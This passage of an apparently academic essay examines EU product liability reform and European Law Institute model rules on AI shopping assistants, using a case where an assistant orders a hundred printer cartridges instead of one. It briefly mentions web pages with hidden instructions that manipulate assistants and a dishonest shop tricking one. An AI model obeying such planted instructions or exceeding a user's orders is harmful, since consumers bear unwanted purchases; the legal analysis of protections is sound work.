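Industry objected to the proposal. Insurance Europe warned in *Key messages on the EC proposal for a revision of the PLD* that the changes would "compromise insurers' ability to price risk", especially for psychological harm. Bauer and Sisto (2023) raised similar concerns about the risks of software in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*. Goyens had already answered this kind of objection, writing that people in the 1980s had predicted a flood of claims and much higher premiums, and that neither had come. But her precedent is weaker than it looks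 because, as Koch and colleagues pointed out, victims in most member states had other ways to claim and hardly used the directive in its first decades.

The negotiators kept software within the new liability rules but excluded free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Agreement between the Council and the European Parliament makes EU liability rules*. The Council adopted the text on 10 October 2024 as Directive 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. The 1985 rules will continue to govern older products, so courts will need both for years. The new directive does not bind Britain, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old one.

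| Subject | Twigg-Flesner's principle (2021) | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Other areas of law | Coordinate with product safety and sales law | Uses definitions from product safety law; courts presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules |
| Product | Include digital content and certain digital services | Includes software, AI systems and digital manufacturing files; treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to function |
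| Liable businesses | Reflect modern supply chains | Adds firms that substantially modify products, fulfilment companies and, in some cases, online platforms |
| Defect | Take account of updates | Courts consider whether the product can learn, how it affects other products and when it left the manufacturer's control |
| Damage | Consider including data | Includes loss of data not used for professional purposes; removes the €500 threshold |
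| Proof | Let victims prove that a linked system was defective as a whole | Has no such rule, but courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or causation in difficult cases |
| Defences | Adapt them to updates | Manufacturers remain liable for defects due to updates, or missing safety updates, within their control |
| Recourse | Create a clear EU system | Confirms the right to recourse but leaves most of the detail to national law |

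The owner of the burnt phone would be better off under the new rules, because the manufacturer would be liable for its own faulty update and the app's developer could also be liable as a manufacturer. She might still struggle to show which of them was responsible, and Twigg-Flesner's rule on linked systems would have helped her with this only if the two companies had a contract with each other. The shopper would also be better protected if the dishwasher part injured her, because the CAD file is now a product. But she could claim against its designer only if he had supplied the file commercially, so courts will again have to distinguish traders from hobbyists.

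The directive moved in the direction Twigg-Flesner had proposed on most points, but this doesn't show that he influenced it. The expert group had made several of the same suggestions in 2019, and BEUC and the European Parliament had called for reform before his paper appeared. The ELI's later proposals went further than the directive in places. For example, Koch and colleagues wanted to abolish the ten-year limit on claims, but the EU kept it, extending it to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

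### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier to claim under national fault-based rules for harm involving AI, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. In Twigg-Flesner's terms, it would have been a level 1 change, a special regime alongside the general law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

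Koch and colleagues had been ambivalent about special rules for AI. They asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to get compensation than someone hit by an ordinary one. But they warned that fault-based liability might leave some victims of AI without compensation, and that product liability would not cover every kind of harm. The new PLD does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system, for instance, because she has suffered no injury or property damage. Without the second directive, she depends on discrimination law and national liability rules.

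It is also unclear how far the new PLD applies to AI. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* asks whether the directive covers social media and AI chatbots. The directive treats software as a product but not information, and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is software that supplies information.

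## AI assistants that make contracts for consumers, 2022 to 2026

The new product liability rules cover software that injures people or damages their property. A shopping app that orders the wrong thing normally does neither, so its user has to rely on contract and consumer law. In March 2022 the European Law Institute (ELI) began a three-year project on how that law should treat such apps. Twigg-Flesner was one of the Reporters, or lead authors, with Christoph Busch from Germany, Marie Jull Sørensen from Denmark and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell from Spain. A fifth Reporter, Dariusz Szostek from Poland, left in October 2023.

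Twigg-Flesner was the group's "person-with-the-file", which probably means he looked after the master draft. But the texts are joint work, and no single article should be credited to him. He told the European Law Institute that the drafting was difficult because of "quite a bit of uncertainty about the current technological capabilities".

### Two contracts and eight principles

The Reporters define a digital assistant as an application that takes over one or more steps in making or performing a consumer's contract. It can be a separate app, part of an online marketplace, or part of a machine, such as a coffee maker that counts the pods it has used and orders more.

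Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to buy ink for her printer. Her contract with the company that supplies the assistant is Contract 1. When the assistant orders a cartridge, she and the shop make Contract 2, which the Reporters also call an algorithmic contract. The assistant is not a party to either contract.

In the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report, the Reporters asked whether EU consumer law could cope if many people shopped this way. ADM here means the use of algorithms, including AI, to take decisions such as whether to conclude a contract. They proposed eight principles:

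1. The law treats the assistant's acts as the consumer's own.
2. Contract 2 is an ordinary consumer contract, and the trader has the same duties as in any other sale.
3. Traders must still provide the required information before the sale.
4. Traders may not block assistants, or treat the people who use them differently, without a good reason.
5. An assistant should reveal that it is one, whether a consumer or a trader is using it.
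6. The rules against manipulating consumers should also protect their assistants, for example against hidden instructions on a web page.
7. Consumers must be able to set and change the assistant's criteria, and suppliers must disclose any that they have set in advance.
8. Suppliers must disclose conflicts of interest.

Most of the scheme depends on the first principle, a rule of attribution that determines whose act an assistant's act is in law. The Reporters thought it fair to hold consumers to their assistants' choices only if the consumers kept control. Consumers would need to be able to change the settings, switch the assistant off, and stop a purchase before it became binding, for example after a phone alert. The Reporters preferred this to making consumers approve every order, which fits badly with automation. They also decided against a new cooling-off period, because EU law already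 lets consumers cancel many online purchases.

Keeping the information duties was a cautious choice, since a good assistant might gather more information than any shopper could and make a long notice from the trader pointless. The Reporters pointed out that the language models of 2023 produced plausible text rather than reliable facts. They also relied on the EU's Court of Justice, which has held that what a person actually knows does not affect her status as a consumer. However, if a shop hides a fact and the assistant finds it anyway, the user may have no claim for compensation because the omission did her no harm, although a regulator could still act against the shop.

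A trader might have a good reason to refuse assistants if many automated requests threatened to overwhelm its website. Twigg-Flesner's (2023) slides for the Reading seminar, *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, included possible wording for the fourth principle. It would give consumers a right to use assistants, and a contract term that restricted this right would not bind them.

The Reporters concluded that the main consumer directives were almost ready for digital assistants and needed mostly minor changes, such as adding terms that force consumers to use an assistant to the EU's list of potentially unfair contract terms. By "ready" they meant only that current levels of protection would survive, not that the law would be the best possible.

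The finding is also partly due to the Reporters taking no position on how people conclude contracts or when a mistake makes a contract invalid. Both are mainly matters for national law. On his last slide before the discussion, Twigg-Flesner listed contract conclusion and unexpected decisions as the "big question" for the next stage.

### The DACC Model Rules

The ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts, or DACC Model Rules, came out in May 2025. The Reporters had originally planned to cover contracts between businesses too, but the final text covers only consumer contracts. Its 25 articles are divided into five chapters, on general principles, the design of assistants, Contract 1, Contract 2 and suppliers' liability to third parties.

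Sørensen explained the main provisions at a launch event, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 6 requires the supplier to give the consumer control. The assistant must ask her to confirm a purchase or give her a chance to object, or the supplier must let her opt out entirely. In 2023 the Reporters had leaned towards giving consumers a chance to object. Offering a choice makes sense, since someone who is happy to let an assistant buy milk may want to confirm a flight.

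Article 12 requires suppliers of assistants to disclose conflicts of interest, as Busch (2026) noted in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*. For example, a printer manufacturer that supplies the assistant earns more when the assistant chooses the manufacturer's own cartridges. The Reporters had considered requiring assistants to serve only the consumer but thought disclosure more workable. Disclosure is a weak remedy for people who have delegated their shopping to avoid reading. Busch, writing alone, has since suggested that suppliers may also need a duty of "loyalty by design".

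Under Article 15, a supplier that becomes aware of a problem with a trader has to warn its users. This is a much lighter duty than vetting every online trader. Under Article 22, the law no longer treats an assistant's act as the consumer's if the assistant's behaviour departs from reasonable expectations.

### One cartridge or a hundred

Suppose the woman tells her assistant to reorder one cartridge and it orders a hundred. The two ELI texts lead to different results.

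| Question | Interim Report (2023) | DACC Model Rules (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind her? | Yes, unless national law makes Contract 2 invalid | No, if the order departs from reasonable expectations |
| What can the shop claim? | The price of a hundred cartridges, from her | Nothing from her under Contract 2, but it may have a claim against the assistant's supplier |
| What can she claim from the supplier? | Remedies under Contract 1, because the assistant does not conform | Remedies under Contract 1, but she has lost less |

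Under the 2023 approach, her first protection is the alert on her phone. If she misses it, the contract stands. She can normally still cancel an online purchase within 14 days and return the cartridges, perhaps at her own expense. That would solve most of this problem, but EU law gives her no such right for fresh food or a hotel room on fixed dates.

She would then have to rely on Contract 1. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content entitles her to a working assistant, a price reduction or an end to the contract, but none of these would compensate her for the ninety-nine unwanted cartridges. The directive leaves damages to national law. Twigg-Flesner raised this difficulty in his slide on unexpected decisions, where he named non-conformity under Contract 1 as the current solution and then added "But: remedies?" He also asked whether the situation was like a mistake in contract law.

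Article 22 protects the consumer directly, and she does not have to sue a software company to get her money back. An order for a hundred cartridges instead of one is an easy case. It would be harder if the assistant had bought three because they were on special offer, especially if she had told it to look for good value. Courts would have to decide what people can reasonably expect from a kind of software that changes every few months.

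The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) had taken a different view in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law attributes an automated system's act to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Users cannot escape attribution just because the result was unexpected, though other legal rules, such as those on mistake, may still help them. According to the Edinburgh Centre for Commercial Law, the model law does little more than extend contract law to automated contracts. The DACC Model Rules add design duties. UNCITRAL's rule is easier to defend between two companies, which can be expected to test the systems they use, than against a consumer whose assistant makes a purchase she did not want.

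### Objections from Tang and Staudenmayer

At the webinar on 24 June 2025, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, doubted that the ELI had avoided the law of agency, under which one person can make contracts for another. The Reporters treat an assistant as a tool, but Tang thought it had several features of an agent. Article 22 supports her view, because it has much the same effect as the rule that an agent who exceeds his authority does not normally bind the person who appointed him. The Reporters had said in 2023 that their attribution rule was separate from agency law but that they might borrow from it later, so the resemblance does little to undermine their position.

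Her concern about fairness to traders is more serious. The shop received what looked like a normal order, packed a hundred cartridges and may have turned other customers away. It could not see the woman's instructions. Agency law often protects a trader in this position if the customer gave the trader good reason to think the agent had authority. Traders might therefore do better if the Reporters had followed agency law more closely.

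A claim against the assistant's supplier could compensate the shop, which may be why the DACC Model Rules have a chapter on liability to third parties. But Tang also thought that some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation. It is hard to satisfy both concerns, because if the consumer doesn't pay when an assistant goes wrong, the trader or the supplier has to.

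Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who had co-edited the 2016 book that included Twigg-Flesner's chapter on 3D printing, also spoke. He welcomed the legal certainty the rules would bring but warned that some might go too far and hold back innovation with rigid obligations.

The European Law Institute records no direct reply from the Reporters to either critic. Sørensen stressed the consumer safeguards, and the discussion turned to insurance and to whether suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk. In the cartridge case they probably are, since a supplier can test its assistant and limit the size of an order. The argument is weaker when someone else is at fault, for instance when a dishonest shop has tricked the assistant. The rules also scale some obligations to the size of the business, which should help small suppliers.

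### Twigg-Flesner's own argument

Twigg-Flesner's own work starts closer to his critics' position than the DACC Model Rules might suggest. In *Consumers, Digital Delegates, Contract Formation and Consumer Law*, he called it a trap to assume that anything new needs new laws. He wanted a "dispassionate view" of where AI might be useful and whether it raised fundamentally new issues.

Twigg-Flesner and Howells turned this caution into a method. Lawmakers should first identify the exact problem, as Twigg-Flesner had urged in 2016, and then test each possible response: adjusting an existing rule, writing a similar rule for the digital setting, or regulating the technology itself instead of giving consumers more rights. They may combine these responses, as long as the result does not weaken consumer protection. Twigg-Flesner and Howells apply the method to product liability and to digital assistants.

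The DACC Model Rules combine existing law, extensions of it and new regulation. Contract 1 fits largely within existing law on digital content, and the protection of assistants from manipulation extends a rule that already protects people. The design duties in Article 6 are new. The method is sensible, but it doesn't settle disputes like the one over Article 22, where people can agree on the problem and still disagree about who should bear the loss.

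Twigg-Flesner's chapter in *Disruption, Innovation and Realignment in UK Consumer Law and Policy* (2026), which he edited with James Devenney, is about Britain. He first considers how assistants would affect consumers' autonomy, then whether the law needs new rules. He also questions the assumption that consumers know less than traders, which the Reporters had left unchallenged in 2023.

There is good reason to question it. Busch points out that AI agents can process far more information than people and pick out what matters to a particular buyer. But the woman with the printer may learn a great deal about cartridges from her assistant and still know almost nothing about how it chooses between them. Her lack of information would then be a problem mainly in Contract 1, which would be a reason to move some of the protection there, as much of the DACC Model Rules already does.

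Twigg-Flesner concludes that the rules are a template for developing UK consumer law. Britain would have to adapt them. UK rules on digital content mostly apply only when the consumer has paid, so a consumer who uses a free assistant could have few rights under Contract 1. She might need Article 22 more than a German buyer would, because English law usually excuses a mistake like hers only if the seller knew or should have known about it.

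### Shopping agents and the law in late 2026

When the Reporters wrote their interim report, they had no reliable market data and could cite only early experiments such as Auto-GPT. By 2026, 46% of consumers in the EU were using AI tools to discover products and 63% to compare them, according to a McKinsey survey that Busch cites. They mostly still did the buying themselves. Busch also quotes a forecast that agents will handle 10% to 20% of online purchases in 2030.

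Busch is less confident about EU law than the Reporters were in 2023, and describes its "insufficient agent-readiness". For example, an online shop must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that she is agreeing to pay, usually by clicking a button. Some agents now deal with shops directly through software protocols, without any button. It is also unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement for her. A technical fix, such as a machine-readable version of the button, may be enough, so the 2023 finding could still be roughly right. But Busch expects that many rules will need this kind of technical adaptation.

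In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published research and guidance on 9 March 2026. In the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, the authority wrote that agentic AI "could mark a step change in how people use AI". A business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company built the system, according to the law firm Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover, as another firm noted in Ashurst's *Free agent?*

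The guidance explains existing law to businesses. It would matter to the woman if her assistant's supplier had misled her about what the assistant could do. Contract law, not the CMA's enforcement powers, determines whether she has to pay for a hundred cartridges.

The EU could make new rules through the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission was expected to propose later in 2026, according to Busch, Fletcher and Ledger in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*. But the debate has centred on other subjects, such as addictive design and manipulative websites. According to *The Digital Fairness Act and the future of EU consumer law*, from CERRE, a think tank on regulation, it was becoming clear that the act would focus on protecting minors.

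In October 2025, MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission was also considering an expert group to draft model terms for automated contracts. Businesses could put these in their contracts without waiting for legislation.

The ELI and UNCITRAL started their own project on model terms in December 2025, and it is due to run until March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). Twigg-Flesner is again a Reporter, this time with Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell as the only other one. Busch, Sørensen and Tang are on the advisory committee.

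The two Reporters, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, are starting with contracts between businesses. Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026) is a working draft from May that the ELI has not approved. In it, they explain that legislators have other priorities and that new laws will probably take time. Under their main term on attribution, the company that uses a system bears the legal effects of what the system does. They also offer four ways to deal with unexpected outcomes.

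If an office's system ordered a hundred cartridges instead of one, the simplest version would release the office from the order, as long as the contract treated this as an unexpected outcome. Under another version, the office could only ask the seller to review the order with it. A third would let the office reject or keep the order, but it would have to give prompt notice either way. Under the strictest version, the office would lose its right to get out of the order if it did not notify the seller promptly.

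The notice requirements partly address Tang's concern about traders, because a seller would find out quickly whether it had a sale. The parties can also decide what counts as unexpected, based on the limits in their contract, the settings the user chose or what both sides could reasonably expect.

Consumers rarely get to negotiate such terms. The draft acknowledges that its terms would need adjusting for consumer contracts, where the EU's rules on unfair terms apply. If a shop's standard terms made customers pay for every mistake their assistants made, a court might refuse to enforce those terms.
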